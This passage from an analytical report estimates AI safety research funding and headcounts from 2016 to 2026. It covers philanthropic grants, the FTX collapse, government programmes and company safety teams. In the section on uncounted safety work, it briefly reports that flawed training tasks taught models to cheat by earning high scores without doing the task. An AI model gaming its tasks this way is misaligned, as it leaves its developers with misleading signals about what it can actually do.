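| 80,000 Hours, December | about 400 | about 300 | Average of three methods |

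Todd's 100 and McAleese's 277 both refer to technical researchers, so the gap comes from method. Without the "Other" row, McAleese's table has 197 people in 21 groups, or about nine per group. Todd's guess of ten per group was close, but he had fewer than half as many groups and included nobody outside them. In a comment on McAleese's post, Todd said that his thread was off the top of his head and missed the last year of growth. He said he now used 300 for technical researchers, though he thought this was more likely to be too high than too low.

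80,000 Hours based its first figure on the AI Watch database. Its 2022 profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, explains that a researcher estimated what share of each organisation's listed staff worked directly on existential risk from AI. The 90% interval of 100 to 1,500 is wide because this took a lot of judgement and because the database may have missed people, listed some twice or still included people who had left. Issa Rice, who develops AI Watch, says a listing mostly indicates that someone belongs to the safety community. One of McAleese's readers found that the database lacked several well-known researchers and, as far as he could tell, four organisations, including Conjecture and the Alignment Research Center. He also noticed that a popular introduction to effective altruism based its own figure of about 300 partly on AI Watch, so the estimates of 300 were not fully independent.

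In December 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated the number of technical researchers with three methods, using the same definition for each. A new pass through AI Watch gave 196, an adjusted version of McAleese's table gave 267, and a version of Leech's calculation, which includes relevant academic work, gave 580. The highest estimate was about three times the lowest, mainly because the methods differed in how much academic work they included. 80,000 Hours combined the estimates with a geometric mean, which is less sensitive to one high value than an ordinary average, and arrived at about 300 technical researchers and 400 people in total. It said that the rise in the total from 300 to 400 within a year reflected a better estimate rather than a notable change in the number of researchers.

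McAleese's estimate of 277 is the best of these figures for technical researchers because readers could inspect and correct each row. But the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 200 to 400.

### The FTX Future Fund's grants

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, and the Future Fund was a branch of its charitable foundation that supported work on humanity's long-term prospects. The fund opened in February 2022 and, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (2023), planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year.

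In a public update covering grants up to mid-June, the FTX Future Fund (2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI accounted for 76 of them, worth $20 million, which is 29% of the grants but 15% of the money. Sixty of the AI grants, worth $11 million, came through regranting, in which the fund gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars to spend on projects they thought promising. The fund checked their choices for conflicts of interest and possible harm, usually within 72 hours. Another 15 AI grants, worth $5 million, came through an open call for applications, and the fund's staff chose one themselves, for about $5 million.

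Ought, a non-profit research group, received $5 million to build Elicit, a language-model research assistant. The fund hoped the work would help people supervise AI systems by checking their reasoning step by step, but part of the money went to product development. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, received $1.5 million for alignment theory with his students and collaborators. The ML Safety Scholars Program received up to $490,000 to teach as many as 100 students machine learning and safety over nine weeks. Smaller grants included $42,600 to Andi Peng for alignment research and more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 to university students, mostly for summer work on AI safety. A $1 million grant to the Federation of American Scientists for work on immigration and AI policy would not count as technical safety.

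The small grants mattered more to the headcount than to the funding total. Across all causes, 110 of the 168 regrants were for less than $50,000, and those 110 totaled $2 million out of $31 million. A funder can therefore bring many people into a field with a small part of its budget, so its total funding is a poor measure of how many researchers it supports.

The open call was less successful at finding new people. The fund received more than 1,700 applications and accepted 4% of them. It had hoped that founders from outside the field would start new projects, but most of the promising applications came from people already working on these problems or active in effective altruism. Levine was one of the exceptions. A commenter replied that three weeks was too short for an outsider with a full-time job to develop a proposal, so the deadline may partly explain the result. But the result also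 fits Flint's earlier view that the field had more money than good projects to spend it on.

McAleese estimated that the fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August, $12 million more than it had reported by mid-June. The difference could come from new grants in the summer, grants the fund had filed under headings other than AI, or both. For comparison, 80,000 Hours estimated that the world spent about $50 million on reducing the worst risks from AI in all of 2020.

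### The bankruptcy

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's team had resigned the day before, writing in an open letter that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had committed to (Fortune, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, 2022). Some researchers therefore never received grants that were still publicly listed.

Others had to give money back because the people running the bankrupt company tried to recover donations to repay its creditors. McAleese reports that recipients had to return many of the grants made after 11 August, so he left out everything after 1 August. *FTX Examiner Report*, a forum post on the official examination of the bankruptcy, says that more than 50 non-profits returned about $70 million without a lawsuit. This covers FTX's gifts to all causes, and no public breakdown shows how much was meant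 for AI safety. The company's lawyers thought the smallest gifts would cost more to pursue than they would bring in, but the post's author knew of many recipients of less than $50,000 who had received letters asking for money back.

Even a grant that the recipient kept may not have funded any research. One recipient of a small grant wrote in a comment on *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* that after the legal deadline passed, he gave the whole amount to charities working on other problems.

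The $32 million is too high if the fund never paid some of the grants it had announced by August, as McAleese warned, or if recipients later returned them. It is too low if some researchers received grants after 1 August and kept them. It may also include multi-year grants that were only partly for work in 2022.

### Why 2022 is a poor base year

The growth rate of safety funding depends on how the failed Future Fund is counted. Suppose all other funders together gave $70 million in 2022 and $120 million in 2025, an increase of about 20% a year. Including $32 million from the Future Fund raises the 2022 total to $102 million and lowers growth over the same three years to about 6% a year, about a third of the rate without it. If the fund had paid only half of its grants, and only those were counted, growth would be about 12% a year.

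Starting from 2021 is no better, because that year includes the large cryptocurrency gifts to MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. An average over several years would reduce the problem. The Future Fund's grants could also be excluded and reported separately, but that would treat the research they paid for as if it had cost nothing.

The same problem affects estimates of productivity. If other funders gave $70 million and researchers wrote 100 papers in both 2022 and 2023, including the Future Fund would make total funding fall from $102 million to $70 million, and papers per dollar would appear to rise by 46%.

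The headcount has a similar weakness, because McAleese counted in September, while the Future Fund was still operating. Much of his largest row was independent researchers and trainees. They often depended on short-term grants, and some may have left when their funding disappeared. If so, 277 was a temporary peak, and growth measured from it would understate the field's longer trend. McAleese's next count came three years later, too late to show how many had left.

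## 2023 and 2024: philanthropic and government money after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Within a year, many leading AI researchers had signed a statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, the British government had hosted an international summit on AI safety, and the US president had signed an executive order on AI. These events suggest that public attention to AI grew very quickly.

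Philanthropic money was slower to arrive. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, wrote in March 2024 that its grants for reducing catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI, had not yet increased much. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) observed that the risks from AI now had plenty of attention, but that he still saw little money for them from other philanthropists.

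### Why the money lagged

Open Philanthropy's grants for technical safety peaked in 2022. Berger writes in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that the organization significantly expanded its giving to long-term causes that year. ChatGPT came out only a month before the year ended, so it had almost no effect on the peak.

Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because Meta's share price dropped, and it paused new commitments for catastrophic risks until early 2023. After FTX collapsed, it also required such grants to achieve more per dollar. But the collapse also gave Open Philanthropy a reason to give more, because good projects that had relied on FTX now needed another funder.

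Open Philanthropy was also short of staff. Its grants for catastrophic risks had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of people handling them had only doubled. In September 2023, Ajeya Cotra was its only grantmaker working mainly on technical AI safety. Peter Favaloro, who took over the work in late 2024, agreed with a critic that a shortage of grantmakers had limited technical grants, but added that when his colleagues looked for opportunities they had missed, they found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start.

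In 2023, about 600 applicants asked Lightspeed Grants, a new fund financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn, for a total of about $150 million. The fund had planned to give away $5 million, about 3% of that. By July some alignment grantmakers, who had complained for years of too few good projects, were saying that they had run short of money. Both shortages could exist at once, since 600 applications may include only a few dozen that a cautious funder would call excellent. But the applications do show that more people wanted to do safety research than funders were willing to pay.

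The shortage affected small grants in particular. In September 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund expected to fall short by $450,000 a month for the next six months, partly because Open Philanthropy had switched from funding it directly to matching other donors' gifts. The total, $2.7 million, was small compared with Open Philanthropy's budget, but it could have paid for about a hundred grants of $25,000, the fund's median for AI safety.

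### What McAleese's overview adds up

McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, published in July 2023 and updated in January 2025, is the most complete public record of this period. It combines the grant databases of Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the FTX Future Fund, and groups large individual gifts under "Other". The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly gives away Tallinn's money.

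Open Philanthropy was by far the largest funder. According to McAleese, it had awarded about $336 million in AI safety grants since 2017, or 12% of its total giving. About $46 million of that came in 2023. McAleese's average of $1.67 million per grant implies about 200 grants in total.

Some of this money paid for work outside technical safety. McAleese's largest example from 2023 is a $6.9 million grant to Epoch, which mostly tracks trends in AI. That grant was 15% of the year's total. His other examples are closer to technical research, including $4 million for the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the statement on extinction risk, and $2.6 million for interpretability work at EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models.

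McAleese estimated that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2023, well above the roughly $18 million it gave to all causes in 2022. Its AI safety grants averaged $274,000, about a sixth of Open Philanthropy's average.

Including about $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, the three funders gave about $80 million in 2023. The total is about $77 million if Open Philanthropy's $46 million still includes the $3.1 million it passed to that fund. McAleese's chart excludes this overlap. He also counted Lightspeed's grants within the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total to avoid counting Tallinn's money twice. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund has also given to the Long-Term Future Fund, and McAleese mentions no correction for those gifts. Any remaining overlap is probably small, since the Long-Term Future Fund spent so little.

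Grants are so irregular that even a mid-year forecast can be wrong. In July 2023 McAleese expected the main funders to give about 30% less than in 2022, with about $50 million coming from Open Philanthropy. A separate tally that autumn counted about $36 million in Open Philanthropy grants from January to July, a rate of about $60 million for the full year. The final total was $46 million, closer to McAleese's forecast. The two tallies may have classified some grants differently, but a few large grants early in the year can also make a full-year projection too high.

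McAleese found that funding rose by an average of about $13 million a year over the whole period. Like an annual growth rate, this average depends only on the first and last years, so it can't be used to tell whether funding rose or fell after ChatGPT. If funding did rise by the same dollar amount each year, its percentage growth would shrink. For example, an extra $13 million is 26% growth on $50 million but 13% on $100 million.

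McAleese also drew a smoothed trend line to reduce the jumps between years. Each point on it combines the current year's funding with the previous point:

smoothed value = α × this year's funding + (1 − α) × last year's smoothed value

He first set α at 0.33 and later raised it to 0.4, roughly a four-year average, after a reader questioned the weights. A line smoothed this way lags behind changes in funding. If funding had long been $100 million a year and then fell permanently to $70 million, the line would be at $88 million in the first year and still at $76 million in the third.

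McAleese's chart leaves out some smaller donors, including Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and expected to direct more than $10 million to all its causes in 2023. He omitted Longview because it was small and received much of its money from Open Philanthropy.

Uncertainty about the Future of Life Institute's spending leaves a more serious gap in the funding estimates. The institute still held most of the $665 million in cryptocurrency it had been given, and one reader calculated that giving away a tenth of the money each year would raise total AI safety funding by about half. Another doubted that the institute would spend close to $30 million in 2024. These views differ by as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund contributed in all of 2023.

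### How much of the money paid for alignment research

In October 2024 one analyst spent a few hours sorting Open Philanthropy's technical grants by subject. He excluded policy grants, classified the rest mostly by title, and warned that some were certainly in the wrong category. The database listed $28 million in technical grants for 2024 so far, of which about $19 million (68%) was for evaluations and benchmarks. Evaluations test what an AI system can do or how it behaves, and benchmarks are standard sets of tasks for comparing systems. Much of this money came from Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for proposals for benchmarks of how well language models carry out tasks on their own.

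Only about $9 million was left for everything else, including interpretability, robustness, forecasting, training and making systems follow human values. The analyst found that funding outside evaluations had fallen by about 80% since 2022. If $9 million is what remained after that fall, the 2022 figure was about $45 million. This is a rough estimate, since a fall of 75% to 85% would imply a figure between $36 million and $60 million.

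An Open Philanthropy grantmaker replied that the figure for 2024 was too low to compare with earlier years because two months of the year remained and some approved grants were not yet on the website. The final figures support this. Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024 and spent roughly $25 million on benchmarks for language-model agents, according to its report *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*.

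That leaves up to $25 million for other technical work, well above the analyst's $9 million. Some of it may have paid for other kinds of evaluation, so funding for research outside evaluations was probably between $9 million and $25 million, which is 44% to 80% less than the $45 million in 2022. The analyst was right that this funding fell, but his 80% is probably too high.

The $50 million in 2024 looks like fairly steady support for technical safety as a whole, but a sharp decline for alignment research in the narrow sense. Even the $25 million is too high a figure for alignment alone, since it covers interpretability and other subjects. Open Philanthropy also judged that most work on agent foundations (the mathematical theory of how ideal agents reason and choose) fell below its standard for funding.

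The analyst and the grantmaker disagreed about how much this shift matters. The analyst worried that evaluations would reveal when dangerous systems had arrived without preventing anyone from building them. The grantmaker answered that test results can persuade companies and governments to adopt safeguards that take time or money. He may well be right about the value of evaluations, but a better test for dangerous abilities doesn't make a system pursue the right goals. Most of the benchmark money therefore doesn't belong in a comparison of alignment papers with funding.

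Many grants last several years, so research may not have fallen as soon as new grants did. Open Philanthropy also funds much of the training of new researchers from a separate field-building budget, so the number of people entering the field could grow while grants for alignment research fell. MATS, one of the programmes it supports, accepted about 60 of its 460 applicants in the summer of 2023 and by 2024 was training more than 100 people a year.

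Open Philanthropy later concluded that it had spent too slowly on technical safety. It blamed the difficulty of hiring senior staff and its disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. It also thought it had been slow to recognise that more capable AI systems made technical safety research more useful, because researchers could now test ideas about dangerous behaviour directly.

### Three totals for one funder

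Open Philanthropy's 2024 total also depends on which programmes it includes. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the funder committed $168 million that year across technical safety, security and building the field. That is more than three times the $50 million for technical research and six times the $28 million listed in the database in October.

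McAleese's $46 million for 2023 doesn't give a sound growth rate when compared with either the $168 million or the $50 million, because it includes some work that isn't technical research but doesn't clearly cover all the programmes in the larger total. The first comparison would suggest that funding grew by 265% in a year, and the second that it grew by 9%.

The database was also becoming less complete. In 2024, about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed across all causes came from donors other than its main funders, and the database generally omits such money. If other donors' share keeps growing, a count based on the database will understate growth.

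### Government money

The British government announced £100 million, about $125 million at the time, for its Foundation Model Taskforce. This was more than the three main philanthropic funders together gave to AI safety in 2023, but it was a single announcement, and the taskforce had yet to hire most of its staff. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, with a stronger focus on national security, according to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). The minister responsible told Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities the institute had always had.

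DSIT, the government department that runs the AI Security Institute, stated in its annual report for 2025 to 2026 that the institute had grown to over 100 technical staff and tested more than 30 advanced models. The institute gives the same staff figure, though this is hardly independent confirmation. That is more than a third of the 277 technical researchers McAleese counted worldwide in 2022. Some of these staff are probably engineers who maintain testing software, such as the institute's open-source platform Inspect, so not all of them would belong in a count of researchers.

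If each technical employee cost £250,000 a year, including computing and support staff, 100 of them would cost £25 million a year, and the £100 million would last four years. The £250,000 is an assumption, and the institute was smaller when it started. Even so, counting the whole £100 million in 2023 would greatly overstate that year's research.

In 2024 the UK government also announced £8.5 million for outside researchers working on systemic AI safety, which concerns how institutions and infrastructure can withstand the effects of AI. McAleese expected most of the money to reach researchers only in 2025. The government added a £5 million fund for AI security research in March 2025.

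The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $10 million on safety research in each of 2023 and 2024. It invited proposals from universities and non-profits for better ways to monitor AI systems, make them reliable in unfamiliar conditions and examine their internal workings. McAleese took the call to cover robustness, the detection of unusual inputs, interpretability and perhaps research on systems that deceive their developers. Most definitions of technical safety include this work, but only part of it is alignment research.

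The programme was about 1% of the foundation's yearly computer science budget, but it was large for academic safety research. McAleese cautiously estimated other academic funding at $1 million a year, so the programme raised his 2023 figure to $11 million. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million, and the government contributed $15 million, which is $7.5 million a year if spread evenly.

Other public programmes are harder to classify. In 2022 Britain's main research funding agency announced £117 million to train at least 500 doctoral students in AI. Trustworthy AI was one of several priorities, alongside health, agriculture and defence. If 5% of the students worked on safety, the programme would add 25 researchers and about £6 million over four years, and if 20% did, it would add 100 researchers and £23 million. Counts of safety funding usually exclude this money.

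### Funding by source, 2022 to 2024

The table collects these figures but excludes company spending and company grant schemes. Most of the amounts are commitments, a few are plans, and none are amounts researchers spent. Some of the money appears in more than one row, so adding up a column would overstate the total.

| Source | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, technical research | About $45M excluding evaluations (commitments, inferred) | Unknown | About $50M, including about $25M for benchmarks (commitments) |
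| Open Philanthropy, broader totals | Unknown | $46M for AI safety (commitments) | $168M for technical safety, security and building up the field (commitments) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $18M for all causes (commitments) | About $30M (commitments) | Unknown |
| FTX Future Fund | About $32M, some of it unpaid or returned (commitments) | None | None |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Unknown | About $4.3M (commitments) | Over $5M (planned grants) |
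| Future of Life Institute | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| UK taskforce and institute | None | £100M (commitment) | £8.5M for outside research (commitment); own spending unknown |
| US National Science Foundation programme | None | $10M (planned spending) | $10M (planned spending) |

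## Safety teams inside AI companies, 2016 to 2026

AI companies pay for safety research out of revenue and investment, so this spending doesn't appear in any grant database. Estimating it requires knowing how many people do the work, and most headcount figures come from people outside the companies.

Farquhar estimated that DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain had about five safety researchers between them at the end of 2016. McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* estimated that DeepMind had 20, OpenAI 20 and Anthropic 15 in September 2022. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that Google DeepMind had 30, OpenAI 15 and Anthropic 40 in 2025. The three companies' total therefore rose from 55 to 85, or 16% a year. His count of the whole technical field more than doubled over the same period, so the companies' share of it fell from about 20%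 to 14%.

A reader of the 2025 count was surprised that Anthropic and DeepMind had so few safety researchers. McAleese replied that he had worked partly from the companies' research agendas and publications, and could be underestimating teams that had grown quickly. Growth rates for single companies are even less certain. Anthropic's estimated rise from 15 researchers in 2022 to 40 in 2025 is 39% a year, but his interval for 2022 ran from 5 to 40. Even if the 2025 estimate is right, the team's growth could have been anywhere from zero to a doubling every year.

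### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave no team size, but said that members came from the previous alignment team and other teams in the company, and that OpenAI wanted to hire more. Members who had already worked on alignment did not increase the field's headcount. OpenAI kept the team separate from its work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT, so the team fits a narrow definition of alignment research well.

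OpenAI also promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on the problem over the next four years. Experiments on large models need a lot of computing power, which headcounts don't include. OpenAI never made clear whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year, according to a person whose account Quartz relayed. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, from 100 units in the first year to 800 in the fourth, the team's share would fall from 20% to 2.5% at 20 units a year, or from 5% to 0.6% at 5 units a year.

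The team seems to have received much less than either amount. Fortune (2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that OpenAI never allocated the promised computing power. Instead, the team got far less through the ordinary computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. The sources were anonymous, but their accounts agreed. Counting the announced 20% as a resource for safety research would probably overstate what the researchers had to work with.

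OpenAI also funded researchers outside the company through a $10 million grant programme, launched in December 2023 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. According to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, universities, non-profits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for computing and research. Applicants needed no experience in alignment. At those sizes, $10 million could pay for 5 to 100 grants. Schmidt's philanthropic organisation reportedly supplied at least half of the money, so OpenAI's contribution may have been $5 million or less.

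McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* lists one other company scheme from that period. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a $10 million fund. It was mainly for new ways of evaluating models, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Grants like these pay people at universities and non-profits, so they count towards funding totals but not company headcount.

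Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and merged it into its broader research, as Goldman (2024) reported, citing Bloomberg.

The main figures on departures come from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024. That August, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported his estimate that about 30 people had worked there on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work, and that about 16 remained. Goldman named ten people who had left, including Leike and the cofounders Sutskever and John Schulman. If all ten were among the 30, they account for most of the drop of about 14.

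Kokotajlo's figures differ in scope from McAleese's. They may include governance staff, such as Kokotajlo himself, and they track one group over time, so they exclude any replacements OpenAI hired. Even so, his 16 is close to McAleese's 15 for 2025. Going by McAleese's two counts alone, OpenAI's team shrank slowly, by about 9% a year. If Kokotajlo is roughly right, the team instead grew to about 30 and then lost nearly half its members within months.

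### Google DeepMind's own figures

In August 2024, DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team, the company's main group working on existential risk, wrote that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. When a reader asked how large the team was, a member answered that any figure from 30 to 50 people was defensible, depending on who was counted. That range excluded people who worked on the safety of existing products or on robustness to attacks.

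These figures fit well with McAleese's estimate of 20 people in September 2022. Dividing 30 to 50 by 1.37 gives 22 to 36 people at the end of 2023, and dividing again by 1.39 gives 16 to 26 at the end of 2022.

McAleese's figure of 30 for 2025 fits less well. A year earlier, when the team was growing by nearly 50% a year, the team member had given a range that started at 30. A reader of the 2025 count thought the team had more than 40 people by then. Unless the team shrank during that year, McAleese's figure is probably too low by ten or more.

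Another update from the team, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), gave no headcount. It reported that in 2024 the team did much of the work on Google's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from its most advanced models. By 2026 a large number of teams across Google shared that work, which makes a headcount harder to produce.

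The team was also recruiting in all its research areas. Farquhar and Shah (2026) mentioned in the announcement, *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, that many former members now worked on safety at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. Such moves change the size of each team but not of the field, so the departures from OpenAI in 2024 were not necessarily losses to safety research.

### Anthropic, Meta and xAI

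Anthropic has the largest company team in McAleese's 2025 count, with 40 people. He listed them under interpretability, but Anthropic says it also has researchers who train its model Claude to be honest and harmless, test its behaviour and investigate unintended actions. If the figure mainly reflects interpretability work, it undercounts Anthropic's safety researchers.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also moved temporarily from model training to safeguards and security. The effort began in early April, when the security team concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Each team had to meet set conditions before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

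The 150 engineers don't belong in a count of alignment researchers, because the results Anthropic listed were mostly ordinary computer security. Staff reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default and retired old infrastructure. This work may prevent serious harm, but it isn't research on making AI systems behave as intended. If all 150 worked on it full time for three months, counting them would add about 38 full-time equivalents for the year, nearly as many as McAleese estimated for the whole safety team.

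McAleese estimated that Meta had 5 people on a superintelligence alignment and safety team that began in 2025. His list has no row for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but that doesn't mean he estimated zero people there.

The table below brings the figures together by company.

| Company | Date | People | Who stated it | Who is in the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google Brain | End of 2016 | 0.5–1.5 | Farquhar | Full-time equivalents in technical safety |
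| OpenAI | September 2022 | 20 (5–50) | McAleese | Full-time technical researchers |
| OpenAI | Early 2024 | About 30 | Kokotajlo, to Goldman | Staff working on AGI safety, perhaps including governance |
| OpenAI | August 2024 | About 16 | Kokotajlo, to Goldman | Those of the 30 who remained |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 15 | McAleese | Full-time technical safety staff |
| DeepMind | End of 2016 | 3–4 | Farquhar | Technical safety group |
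| DeepMind | September 2022 | 20 (5–60) | McAleese | Full-time technical researchers |
| Google DeepMind | August 2024 | 30–50 | A member of the team | AGI Safety and Alignment team |
| Google DeepMind | 2025 | 30 | McAleese | Full-time technical safety staff |
| Google DeepMind | 2025 | Over 40 | A reader of McAleese's count | Safety team |
| Anthropic | September 2022 | 15 (5–40) | McAleese | Full-time technical researchers |
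| Anthropic | 2025 | 40 | McAleese | Full-time technical safety staff |
| Meta | 2025 | 5 | McAleese | Superintelligence alignment and safety team |

### What company teams cost

McAleese's estimate of $32 million a year for company teams is what the same people would cost at non-profits. He put the cost of each employee at about twice their salary, estimating that payroll taxes, health insurance and pensions add about 30% and that offices, travel, events and computing make up the rest.

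The next table shows his inputs. The last column multiplies the middle of each team-size range by the cost per employee.

| | Team size | Median salary | Cost per employee | Yearly cost at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $5.0M |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $7.5M |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $15.0M |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $3.0M |
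| **Total** | | | | **$30.5M** |

The midpoints give nearly the same result as McAleese's model. Anthropic accounts for half of the total. Its row doesn't quite follow the rule of two, since twice $360,000 is $720,000, and correcting this would add $3 million. Conjecture, a small London company, accounts for $3 million of the total, so the three large companies cost about $27.5 million at his figures.

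The range of $19 million to $54 million is narrower than the sum of the companies' separate ranges, about $12 million to $73 million, because in McAleese's model, errors at different companies partly cancel. As with his 2022 headcount, the errors may not cancel, in which case the range is too narrow.

The table below gives a new calculation using later team sizes and some newer pay data. In July 2026 Google advertised a safety research engineer's job at $174,000 to $253,000 a year plus equity, according to a job-board copy of Google's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026). The midpoint is about $214,000, close to McAleese's older guess. The table uses that midpoint for DeepMind and McAleese's salaries for OpenAI and Anthropic, and assumes that Meta pays as much as OpenAI. It uses a team size of 40 for DeepMind, the middle of the 2024 range, and McAleese's 2025 figures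 for the other companies.

| | Team size | Salary | Cost per employee (salary × 2) | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 40 | $214,000 | $427,000 | $17.1M |
| OpenAI | 15 | $290,000 | $580,000 | $8.7M |
| Anthropic | 40 | $360,000 | $720,000 | $28.8M |
| Meta | 5 | $290,000 | $580,000 | $2.9M |
| **Total** | **100** | | | **$57.5M** |

Without Meta, the total is $54.6 million, about twice the cost of the three large companies under McAleese's original figures. Nearly all of the increase comes from headcount, which rises from 50 to 95. Better counting may explain part of this rise, since his original midpoint for DeepMind was 12 or 13 people, fewer than the smallest team that DeepMind's own growth rates imply for the end of 2022.

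The new total is as sensitive to its assumptions as the old one. It would be $46 million with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's ratio of expenses to wages (1.6) and $95 million with Redwood's (3.3). If Anthropic's team had 80 people instead of 40, the total would be $86 million. The calculation also leaves out equity. If everyone received equity worth as much as their salary, the total would be about $86 million.

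Computing power could matter more than all of these. The multiplier of two comes from small non-profits, while company researchers run experiments on some of the largest models in the world. A company that spent $5 billion a year on computing and used 1% of that for safety research would spend $50 million on it, almost as much as the entire estimate for four companies. Estimates based on salaries are best read as staff costs, and the companies' total spending on safety research could be several times higher.

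### Safety work that outsiders miss

Counts based on team pages and publications leave out people who work on safety only part of the time, such as those who repaired Anthropic's training tasks in April 2026. The company had found that flawed tasks can teach a model to cheat by earning a high score without doing what the task asks, and it was producing new tasks faster than it could check them. It froze all changes to the tasks for about a month and asked the people responsible for each one to test and fix it. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems and put them back into use only after they were fixed.

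This work bore directly on whether Anthropic's models behave as intended, but many of the people who did it were probably not on a safety team, so outsiders could not count them from a team page. If 200 engineers at a company each spent a tenth of their year on such work, they would add 20 full-time equivalents, half of McAleese's figure for Anthropic.

Reorganisations also make safety staff harder to count. Google and Meta, like OpenAI, have spread members of safety teams across the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). The companies argue that safety work should take place everywhere, while critics say a dedicated team can more easily secure resources and influence decisions. Either arrangement could involve the same number of researchers, but outsiders can count only those on a dedicated team. Some people who stayed at OpenAI after 2024 continued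 similar work on other teams, so a count based on named teams would have exaggerated the decline in safety staff.

Much of the work also never leads to a paper. Shah and Farquhar write that most of DeepMind's work on mitigations, the measures that reduce severe risks from its models, is unpublished. The team also hasn't published most of its recent experimental work on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a less capable judge can supervise them. One reason, a team member said in 2024, is that turning known techniques into working safeguards is mostly operational work, which doesn't lend itself to papers.

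Kokotajlo told Goldman of a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said that the communications and lobbying departments had gained influence over what they could publish. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and considered rigorous debate crucial. Kokotajlo was a critic who had already left the company, and outsiders can't easily check his account. But if he was right, a headcount estimate based on publications would have fallen even if no one had resigned.

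Published measures of output per researcher can also depend on whether the headcount includes people whose work is unpublished. Suppose a team of 40 writes 40 papers a year, and then 10 members switch to building monitoring systems for the company's products. If the others write as much as before, the team produces 30 papers, and papers per researcher fall by a quarter even though everyone is working just as hard. If the headcount excludes the 10 because they no longer publish, papers per researcher stay the same.

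Company staff also contribute to research elsewhere. DeepMind's team advised more than 70 outside projects in the two years to July 2026. Counting the papers from these projects but not the advisers' time would make the outside researchers look slightly more productive than they were.

### Product and security work under the name of safety

Companies use the word "safety" for much more than research. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind* lists a mitigations team among DeepMind's safety teams and gives banning accounts, training models to refuse requests and resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) as examples of mitigations. New research on resisting jailbreaks would count as technical safety under most definitions, but banning accounts wouldn't, and much of the refusal training is probably product work.

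Anthropic has a similar mixture. A research group there works on safeguards closely with the broader Safeguards organisation, which builds the infrastructure for deploying models, implements safety mechanisms and maintains policies for users. A count of researchers should include the research group but only a small part of the broader organisation.

Recruitment figures are just as ambiguous. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), Anthropic was hiring 32 safety and security specialists in July 2026 to prevent uses such as weapons development and financial fraud. The summary is weak evidence even for the number. If the number is correct, adding all 32 to McAleese's figure of 40 would raise Anthropic's total by 80%, but some of the recruits might investigate fraud rather than do research.

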